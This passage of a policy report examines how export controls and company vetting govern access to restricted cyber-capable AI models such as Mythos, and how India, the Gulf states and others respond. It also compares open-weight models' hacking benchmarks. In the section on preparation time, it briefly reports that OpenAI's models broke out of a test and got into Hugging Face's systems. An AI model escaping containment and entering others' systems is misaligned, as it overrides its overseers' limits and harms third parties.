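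The encryption precedent supports him less than he suggested. The encryption rules were often harsh, but they applied to published categories of products and buyers, and officials did not impose them on a single company for being uncooperative. Under the military-intelligence rule that the Commerce Department cited in June, a company's refusal to cooperate matters only if it makes foreign spies more likely to get the model.

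Michael's remarks could therefore help a company argue that a future letter was a punishment, as Anthropic argued about the Pentagon's measures. But the limits on court review of export controls would still apply, and the company could lose weeks of foreign sales before any ruling. Officials may seldom need to send such a letter, because the threat of one is credible.

The table shows who made the main decisions as control shifted from Anthropic to the government and then partly back.

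| Decision | April 2026 | June 2026, during the export controls | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to restrict a new model | Anthropic | Commerce Department for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; OpenAI, at the White House's request, for GPT-5.6 | Developers, with government testing under a voluntary, unpublished framework |
| Which American organisations can use it | Anthropic, after talks with officials | Commerce Department for Mythos 5; the government vetted GPT-5.6's first users | Anthropic for its two lower levels; Anthropic and the US government for the top one |
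| Which foreign organisations can use it | Anthropic, though the White House opposed its expansion plan | Commerce Department, which approved none for Mythos 5 | Anthropic for its two lower levels; Anthropic and the US government for the top one |
| Whether British testers get early access | Anthropic | Commerce Department, whose letter cut them off | Developers, since the White House reversed its request in October |
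| Whether to cut off existing users | Anthropic | Anthropic or the Commerce Department | Anthropic or the Commerce Department |

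## How non-aligned states have responded

Developing countries complained about suppliers who refused them dual-use technology long before AI companies began vetting customers. For decades, the leading critics have been the Non-Aligned Movement, whose roughly 120 members include most of Africa and much of Asia, and the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries at the United Nations. They object that the supplier regimes are closed clubs, or cartels, whose members decide among themselves what everyone else can buy. On nuclear technology, they can cite Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits its parties to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, but no treaty gives governments a comparable claim to AI models.

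In December 2021 China took the complaint to the United Nations by sponsoring a General Assembly resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). The resolution notes with concern that "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" persist, calls for control arrangements that are transparent and open to all states, and urges governments not to keep restrictions that conflict with their obligations. Much of this wording came from the Non-Aligned Movement's own summit declarations. But the Assembly adopted it by only 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, so at least about 40 of the Movement's members did not vote for it.

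The United States and the members of the European Union voted against the resolution. Western governments argued that the regimes do not block legitimate trade, that suppliers share sensitive technology more readily when they trust the controls on it, and that the resolution would weaken arrangements that had slowed the spread of weapons. These arguments are stronger for the regimes, which publish their lists, than for Project Glasswing, which began without a published standard. The resolution addresses only governments, so it would not help an applicant that Anthropic refused.

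India was once among the regimes' fiercest critics and one of their main targets, since its nuclear test had prompted suppliers to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But it joined the missile regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, and can now help write lists it used to denounce. It is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which admits members by consensus, and China has opposed its application. India took the same approach to Mythos, asking to join the group of trusted users rather than calling for its abolition.

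### India asks for Mythos

India is the best-documented case among today's non-aligned states, meaning those outside both the US alliance system and China's circle. Its companies acted before its government did. Within ten days of the launch, the payments firms Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications (Paytm's parent) had asked Anthropic to let them test Mythos on their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

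India's government first treated Mythos as a threat. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* reported that Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman met bankers, the central bank and CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyberattacks. On 24 April she called the risks to Indian banks "unprecedented", according to *FM Sitharaman Warns of 'Unprecedented' Risks from Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). She asked the banks' association to help its members strengthen their defences, although nobody had yet attacked an Indian bank with the model. In June the central bank gave banks until the end of the month to assess the threat, according to Kawale and Panda's *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (2026).

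By late April, Indian officials also wanted to use Mythos. They were negotiating with the US government and, separately, with Anthropic at its American headquarters, according to Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. They asked for "equitable" access so that India's critical infrastructure would not be left exposed.

The first results seemed to come quickly. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the news agency PTI, said on 6 June that fewer than ten Indian organisations, including some government bodies, had received access to Mythos in that month's expansion of Glasswing. The unnamed sources did not identify any of them, and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

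Six days later the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, and in July the Indian government was still asking for access. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said on 3 July that India was talking to "American counterparts" about joining Glasswing. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that on 13 July he said a formal process was still being negotiated and named American export restrictions as a hurdle. The Commerce Department had lifted its licence requirement by then, so the remaining obstacle was probably Anthropic's continuing coordination with US officials over foreign members.

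Krishnan's account is hard to reconcile with the June report that some government bodies already had access to the model. They may have lost access after the letter, or he may have been asking on behalf of CERT-In and other agencies that never had it.

While it waited, CERT-In set up a "war room", an isolated system in which its staff used other AI models to test code, find flaws and practise fixing them. Krishnan called this a dry run for Mythos. According to one report, he said the other models could do 60 to 70% of the testing work. According to another, he said they had 60 to 70% of Mythos' capabilities. The first version is more plausible, because Epoch AI had concluded that Mythos' lead in finding flaws was uncertain.

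CERT-In had access by 3 November, about six months after the talks began. IT ministry sources told PTI that the agency would send material to the model slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The caution makes sense because the agency would be showing its country's weak points to a foreign company.

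### Access for democracies

Prime Minister Narendra Modi publicly made India's case for access at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, while both of Anthropic's new models were offline. He argued that access to these models should be "broad and inclusive" because no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all countries are. But his request, in the text on his official website, PMINDIA, was narrower: "Democratic nations should have access to such AI models" to protect their critical infrastructure.

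The argument that every country's security depends on every other's doesn't fit well with the request for a democracy test. If the argument is right, a hospital network in Vietnam or Saudi Arabia needs defending as much as one in India. Such a test would exclude many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which had always asked for non-discriminatory rules. But it would suit India, and it at least gave Washington a criterion that other governments could debate.

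Modi also said at the summit that countries were misusing trade and technology for narrow interests, according to a summary by PMINDIA. He did not break with the United States over this. India had joined the US-led Pax Silica alliance in February, a move Nolan called a significant diplomatic win for Washington. Membership did not protect India or Japan from the June shutdown.

### Founders, investors and Chinese models

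Indian businesspeople reacted to the shutdown more sharply than the government did. India was Anthropic's second-largest market. One day before the letter, the outsourcing company Tata Consultancy Services had announced it would train 50,000 employees to use Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The commentator Prasanto Roy concluded that "American AI models are bound to American geopolitics".

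Mohandas Pai, an investor and former finance chief of the software company Infosys, called for a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees a year, roughly $5 billion. He also wanted about $21 billion in credit guarantees for cloud systems, hardware and chips. The fund's annual budget would be nearly five times the total budget of the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the investment firm Lightspeed, replied that money was not the main constraint. He thought talent and access to computing power mattered more, and India has much more talent than computing power.

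Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, argued that India should use smaller and open models, including Chinese ones, because Washington could cut off access to the American alternatives. His argument is strongest for models whose weights an Indian company has already downloaded, because neither Washington nor Beijing can take those back. If the company runs them on its own machines, its data need not leave the country. The company still has to trust that the developer did not train the model to behave badly in some situations, and it cannot force the developer to publish the next version.

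India's government has been wary of Chinese technology but has not rejected Chinese AI model weights outright. It banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps after a deadly border clash in 2020. But in January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Indian servers.

Other Indians preferred a better agreement with the United States. The Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" through which India would get American models under agreed security conditions. TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) stresses that this is a suggestion for negotiators, not an agreement. It adds that open models can replace American ones in much commercial and government work, but that India has fewer proven alternatives for advanced cybersecurity.

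### What India is building

The Indian government's own answer is mainly the IndiaAI Mission, which began two years before Mythos with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion at the time. Private firms own the processors, and the government decides who can use them and at what price. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) explains that the government subsidises up to 40% of the cost for ordinary users and all of it for start-ups building foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. In return, it takes a stake of about 2 to 4% in those start-ups.

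In July, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models. They included two from Sarvam, a Bengaluru company, and a speech model from Gnani.AI, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The mission had granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million hours of processor time, while Meta used about 31 million to train one model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024. The newest Indian release, Chariot-1, came out on 26 November, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

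Six days after CERT-In's access became known, officials said they might tell critical government departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models altogether, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). This would rule out Chinese models as well as American ones and, taken literally, would stop those departments from using Mythos, which the government had spent six months trying to get. Officials could reconcile the two policies by letting CERT-In test software with Mythos while forbidding departments to build services that depend on it.

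One official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading ones. He named no test, so the figure means almost nothing. A model that drafts documents in Hindi 80% as well as a leading one may find no serious software flaws. Sarvam was reportedly raising $300 million in June, but Krutrim, another well-known Indian AI company, had moved from building models to selling cloud services.

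In July the cabinet also approved 1.27 trillion rupees, about $13 billion, for the semiconductor industry, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). This was far more than the IndiaAI Mission's whole budget. The programme addresses India's dependence on imported chips, which remains even when the models are Indian. It was probably not a response to the shutdown, because a programme that size takes much longer than a month to prepare.

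### Alignment for chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are only loosely non-aligned. Both buy American weapons and host American forces, but they also trade heavily with China, and in 2024 the Emirates joined BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. On AI, they have moved towards the United States in return for hardware.

The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The next year President Trump visited Abu Dhabi to announce a giant AI campus there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, if they met security and reporting requirements.

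The Gulf chip deals are the clearest trade of alignment for access that any non-aligned state has made, and both sides kept their commitments. Once delivered, the chips stay in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, but an American company still decides who can use a restricted model, even if it runs in a Gulf data centre.

Omran Sharaf, the Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, raised that problem after the June shutdown. He told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should be included in the process, so that they applied similar standards together "rather than having something that gets imposed". He wanted the Emirates to help set the controls on dangerous models, and did not object to the controls themselves. This went further than India's request, since a country can get access to a model without having a say in the rules. The American framework is unpublished, so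 it is hard to tell whether Washington has let any foreign partner help set the rules.

### Brazil, South-East Asia and Africa

Brazil, Kenya and Egypt joined India and South Korea as invited partners at the Evian summit (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*), which included discussion of trusted partners. But most of what Brazil and African states have done about dependence on foreign AI began before Mythos and concerns their own languages, research and public services more than hacking.

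Brazil owns its main research supercomputer, Santos Dumont, though Nvidia and the French company Eviden supply chips and technical support. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). South Africa's national computing centre is open to researchers from neighbouring countries, so a small state such as Lesotho doesn't have to build its own.

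Chile coordinates LatAm-GPT, a language model to which more than 30 institutions contribute data. Under the licences, each institution normally keeps ownership of its data and grants only limited rights to train and test models on it. InkubaLM, from South Africa, is a small model for languages such as Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu. Sharma and Munga argue that such models can be useful without the budgets of American companies, but they leave open how well the regional models will perform.

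None of these models was meant to find security flaws in software, as Mythos does. A model that translates Swahili well will not find a flaw in a Nairobi bank's payment system. Government-owned computers could help more than these models, because a government can download a stronger open-weight model, run it on them, and check its own code without showing the code to a foreign company.

South-East Asian governments have tried to buy AI technology from both the United States and China, but they can do so only while neither supplier is able to punish them for buying from the other. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on chips from China's Huawei. The US Commerce Department had warned a week earlier that using those chips could break American export rules, and Malaysia withdrew the announcement almost at once. Two months later it began to require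 permits to re-export advanced American chips.

Indonesian companies took a quieter approach. They built Sahabat-AI, a model for Indonesian languages released in 2024, on weights that Google and Meta had published, so it uses American technology that Washington cannot switch off. Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian consultant, wants governments to do more, and to do it together. In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, he argues that excluded countries lose time to prepare, because a few companies and states learn what a new model can do and start repairing their systems before everyone else finds out.

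Nugraha, writing as a commentator and not for Indonesia's government, proposes a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement" that would warn its members about new risks, share intelligence and bargain collectively over testing. The early-warning part is relatively practical because it needs no access to the model. If Indonesia's central bank learned how an attack on a bank in Lagos had worked, it could look for the same weakness at home.

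### The United Nations and BRICS

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after Fable 5 came back online. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up, argued in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone".

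Tanner and colleagues report that organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during the preparations, and that governments were the only group to put building capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. Companies restrict models in the name of safety, so a government that lacks skilled staff and computers may see a call for more safety as a call for it to wait longer. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went beyond training and equipment and called for guaranteed access for developing countries.

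He could not guarantee it. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The meeting's main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing national and regional efforts without creating a world regulator. Chatham House judged that this could not bind the United States or China but could help other countries agree on common standards. Costa Rica, for example, suggested that by 2027 countries should share basic terms, risk categories and ways of reporting incidents.

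Common incident reports would be useful to a country without Mythos for much the same reason as Nugraha's warning system, but they would not help it get the model. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, the only further session its mandate covers so far.

A second body from that summer, the AI for Good Global Commission, includes government leaders from Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo alongside executives such as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Its stated priority, the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, has little to do with restricted models. But the commission gives a few African leaders regular contact with Anthropic, which their cyber agencies might otherwise have to approach through a web form.

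BRICS leaders also called for the United Nations to lead on AI, in a separate statement at their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro. India took over the chair for 2026. The group includes China, Russia and Iran, and the Commerce Department justified its June letter by the risk that Chinese and Russian military intelligence would get Anthropic's models. Negotiating for access through BRICS would therefore strengthen the American case for refusing India. India has good reason to use the group to promote general principles and to ask for access to Mythos independently.

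China offers its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it first proposed in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up. By then Pax Silica, an American bloc, had 24 signatories. Some of the newest were Latin American, including Argentina, Chile and Costa Rica, which signed less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting. Costa Rica was thus working on common rules at the UN while joining the American bloc, and neither arrangement prevented this.

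### A coalition of middle powers

Delegates at India's AI summit in February had already discussed a coalition of "middle powers", countries with some influence in AI but no leading developer. The shutdown made the idea more popular in both Europe and Asia. The most detailed version is in *India's best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (ThePrint, 2026), by the economist Alicia García Herrero and Soumitra Dutta of the Portulans Institute.

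They think a leading AI laboratory would cost more than India or almost any other state could afford alone, but that a coalition could divide the work. Taiwan and South Korea would supply computing power, the Gulf states would supply energy, and Europe would contribute research and regulation. Brazil and Indonesia would bring large markets, and India would bring data, engineers and experience of running digital services for a billion people. The coalition's combined economy would be larger than that of the United States, and the two writers expect that this would let its members negotiate with AI companies on their own terms.

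A serious weakness of the plan is that Washington could put pressure on the coalition's computing power first in a dispute over access. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and their chips depend on American technology, which can bring them under American export rules. A large combined economy would not help much either unless members refused separate deals, and India, the Emirates and several European governments have all been seeking them.

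García Herrero and Dutta cite a new India–France working group on AI as an early step, and say that the two governments created it in direct response to the restrictions on Anthropic. The evidence for that is thin, since Embassy of India, Paris (2026) lists the group among bilateral agreements that also cover trade, aviation training and railways. But President Emmanuel Macron called for closer cooperation with India on AI two days after the letter (Business Standard, 2026), so the shutdown may at least have added some urgency.

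### What has worked so far

The responses fall into four groups, and most countries have tried more than one.

| Response | Main examples | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining for entry | India's talks with Washington and Anthropic; Gulf deals with Washington | Mythos for CERT-In; advanced chips for the Gulf |
| Hedging between suppliers | Malaysia's Huawei plan; Vembu's case for Chinese models | Malaysia backed down; companies can already run downloaded models |
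| Building at home | IndiaAI Mission; LatAm-GPT; InkubaLM | Working models for local languages and services, but no proven substitute for Mythos |
| Seeking common rules | 2021 resolution; UN Global Dialogue; BRICS | Statements and plans for shared standards, but no right of access |

Bargaining is the only response publicly known to have led to access to Mythos itself. It is less clear how much the bargaining contributed, because Anthropic opened direct access to many more organisations on 6 October, four weeks before the news about CERT-In. India's diplomacy may have secured special terms, or CERT-In may have gained access through an expansion that was happening anyway.

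The difference matters a great deal to smaller countries. India could offer Anthropic its second-largest market and the United States a valuable member of Pax Silica, and it still waited about six months. Kenya could not copy that strategy. But if CERT-In gained access through the October scheme, a Kenyan agency could apply through the same website. Its chances would depend on how Anthropic judged Kenya's laws and, for the most sensitive work, on how American officials judged the application.

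## How long a restriction holds: open-weight models and national programmes

A Kenyan agency that Anthropic turned down could also wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The best of these come from Chinese companies and have usually matched the leading American models within a few months. How much a refusal hurts the agency therefore depends on how long these models take to catch up at hacking, and on what the agency could have fixed with Anthropic's model in the meantime.

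### The test of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested the model together and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

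The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. An early milestone is to reproduce a crash, later ones are to read and write the program's memory at will and to control the order in which its instructions run, and the last is to run any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The best open-weight model at hacking in June, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last milestone on any of the flaws, while the leading closed models reached it on an average of 20.

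The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had also given to Mythos Preview in April. The network has about 20 machines, and the model starts with a foothold inside it.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

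Kimi K3 averaged close to the 16 steps that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had completed, so it was about five months behind on this test.

As in April, the network had no defenders. It also contained a deliberate route to the target, so a well-run bank would be harder to break into. The way Moonshot hosted the model meant the testers could run only some of their tests, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

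The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, to measure the models' full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and an American model, the practical gap was therefore smaller than the gap in scores.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the size of the gap

Moonshot made its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by training Kimi K3 much further. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training to avoid extending what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5%.

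The cuts therefore reversed about a sixth of the improvement. They did little to limit what attackers could download, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Someone with K3.1 Pro's weights could probably also train some of the missing skill back in. Unlike an access programme, Moonshot's approach weakened the model for everyone, including defenders who write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and did not favour any country's users.

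To measure how far behind an open-weight model is, researchers find the first closed model that scored as well and count the time between the two releases. By this method, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts K3.1 Pro 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

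Raschka's comparison also covers Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December. Ergo matched the general score of Claude Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from accessing in June. Less than six months after that restriction, an American company was letting anyone in the world download a model of similar general ability.

The lag in hacking is longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and an earlier DeepSeek model, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The low figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and the high one from simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months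 behind on cyber* gives the newest estimate, for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index.

AISI had warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. By September, GLM-5.3 appeared to have repeated at least part of it. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its head start was real and that rivals' open releases are dangerous, but CAISI had also examined GLM-5.3 and called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

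### What a few months are worth

A simplified example shows what early access can do. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears L months after a restricted one, and a country needs P months to find and fix the flaws in its critical systems. Suppose also that attackers can do nothing until the open-weight model arrives.

- **With early access**, the country starts at month 0 and finishes at month P. If P is shorter than L, it finishes before the attackers start. Otherwise it is exposed for P − L months.
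- **Without early access**, it starts at month L and finishes at month L + P. It is exposed for P months, however long the open model took to arrive.

For L, six months is the low end of Barry's estimate. P is harder to estimate because nobody has published a good measurement for a whole country's critical systems. Three months is a reasonable best case if users install fixes at once, and is in line with the 90 days that open-source maintainers usually get to fix a flaw. Twelve months is an assumption for a country with many old, custom-built systems.

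| Time needed to fix (P) | Exposure if it starts at once | Exposure if it starts when the open model appears |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 3 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |

If L were only four months, the bottom-left figure would rise from six months to eight, and the others would stay the same.

Early access shortens exposure by six months for the country that is slow to make repairs, but by only three for the quick one. Slowness is therefore a better reason to offer help with repairs alongside access than to refuse access.

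India's experience fits the right-hand column better than its six months of negotiation might suggest. When news came in November that CERT-In, its cyber agency, could use Mythos, GLM-5.3 had been public for at least six weeks, and most of the head start on Mythos Preview's abilities had gone. The simple model leaves out the code testing that CERT-In did with other models during some of the wait. With access, CERT-In could also start using whatever the newer versions of Mythos do better. Each new restricted model creates another head start, and a country that always gets access late misses most of it each time.

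The model also assumes that a fix works as soon as someone writes it. Epoch AI tested this assumption with Firefox (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It used GLM-5.3 to identify what patches repaired before they reached users, and to build working exploits for six versions of the browser at about $1,000 each.

Open-weight models also make repeated attempts cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

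Sceptics say that all this makes restrictions futile, since capable models spread anyway, much as encryption software did once anyone could copy the code. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that even a restriction that eventually fails "fails slowly", and a state that lacks the best models for months or years while they are improving quickly is worse off in the meantime. They use this to argue that dependence on foreign models is a real danger, but it also supports the companies' case, because a delay that can hurt a defender can also hold back an attacker.

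AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety research group, thinks defenders need as much of it as they can get, because hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can. He told The Next Web, in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, that the industry should not publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities. But open-weight models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

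The delay is probably worth having, but its value depends on how much people repair during it. Open-source maintainers have so far fixed few of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a wave of serious flaws in October strained the people who respond to cyberattacks. He takes this partly as a good sign, because more people and money are going into repairs.

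A longer delay would not help those maintainers much unless they also had more people to help them. The delay would do more good if more owners of critical systems, in more countries, had access to the model during it, because owners can repair their own code.

### Running a model and training one

A country that does not want to depend on Anthropic's decision can try to build its own alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish two projects that politicians often call "sovereign AI": training a model as good as the leading ones, and running an existing model, with downloaded or licensed weights, on computers the country controls.

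Almost no state can train a leading model of its own. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that training each leading model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion, excluding electricity, and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. The $5 billion a year that one investor wanted for India's AI fund would buy roughly one such cluster. Experienced researchers are also too scarce for a government to hire enough of them just by raising salaries.

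Matching an older model's abilities quickly gets cheaper. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than $10 million in 2026. A determined state can therefore train something like last year's model. Switzerland has partly done this. Mozilla describes how a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Such a model can serve a country's languages and offices well, but it would initially be worse at finding flaws than the open-weight models that attackers can already download.

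Running an existing model costs much less. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that computers able to serve a government and its critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million more, and testing models and training staff costs tens of millions a year. Running a model is harder than downloading its weights, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors working together to run Kimi K3.

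The national programmes that Woodward and Rogoyski compare all leave some foreign dependence in place.

| Place | What it is building | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models and a planned five-gigawatt campus, with about $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips, on American conditions that limit work with China |
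| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion of planned data centres, and Arabic models | American technology and the rules that come with it |
| European Union | Four or five sites with about 100,000 processors each | Processors |
| Japan | Its own models and computers as a fallback | Parts from global supply chains |
| Kenya | Data centres on geothermal power, with foreign partners | Platforms and hardware |
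| Britain | More public computing power, and an open-weight national model due in late 2026 | Access to leading American models |

Even the European sites are small compared with Colossus 2, a single American data centre with about 550,000 processors. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one cluster for training a leading model draws about 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which about 70% of the national AI projects had a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those partners were American.

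These programmes can still be good value, because no foreign company can switch off or watch a model that runs on a country's own computers. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, does not need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski call this capability "a floor, not parity", which seems right. Such a model would have let a government keep working through the June shutdown, though its tools would have been worse than those of the attackers it most feared.

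They add that for a state with little money, a pound spent on basic security almost certainly protects more today than a pound spent on training a model. Most successful break-ins still exploit unpatched software, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. A poor country can install a patch this week, whereas a large programme can take many years, as Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system did when it took 14.

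### Beijing, Washington and the next set of weights

A downloaded model loses value as attackers get newer ones, so its users still depend on the developer to publish the next.

China's government currently benefits when Chinese companies publish model weights. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation to Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia through China's new international AI organisation, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Open weights make the offer more attractive because ministries can use them without US permission.

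But China has its own export controls and could stop its companies from publishing future weights. Woodward and Rogoyski say an attack on Chinese interests by someone using a Chinese model might change Beijing's mind. Such an attack becomes more likely as these models get better at hacking. Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro also show that a developer can publish a model's weights and still hold back the ability that a cyber agency most wants.

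In July, reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models set off a lobbying fight, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, asking it not to restrict publication itself. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it, and were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both companies may sincerely fear misuse, but they would also have more control over who gets dangerous abilities if fewer people could download a Chinese alternative.

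Mozilla reports that by September Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary testing framework did not cover open-weight models. A narrower restriction is still possible. In its letter, the Little Tech Association accepted stricter rules for government and critical infrastructure when a company in an adversary's jurisdiction controls or remotely runs the model. It wanted to leave alone anyone who runs published weights at home.

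Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Cloud companies are an obvious candidate. Few banks own 64 suitable processors, so a Kenyan bank would probably rent them, quite possibly from an American company. The US government could order that company to stop hosting Chinese models, and would then have cut the bank off from both Mythos and its substitute.

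Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves, own or share enough computers to run them, and regularly practise switching over. For a small state, the computers are the expensive part, and sharing them with neighbours is the most realistic way to afford them.

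## Who has the right to decide

The US government could cut a Kenyan bank off from both Mythos and its open-weight substitute, and Anthropic could refuse the bank without asking the government. Whether either has the right to do so depends on when an institution may make decisions for people who had no part in choosing it. Political theorists had already debated this question about international bodies.

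### A standard for bodies that nobody elected

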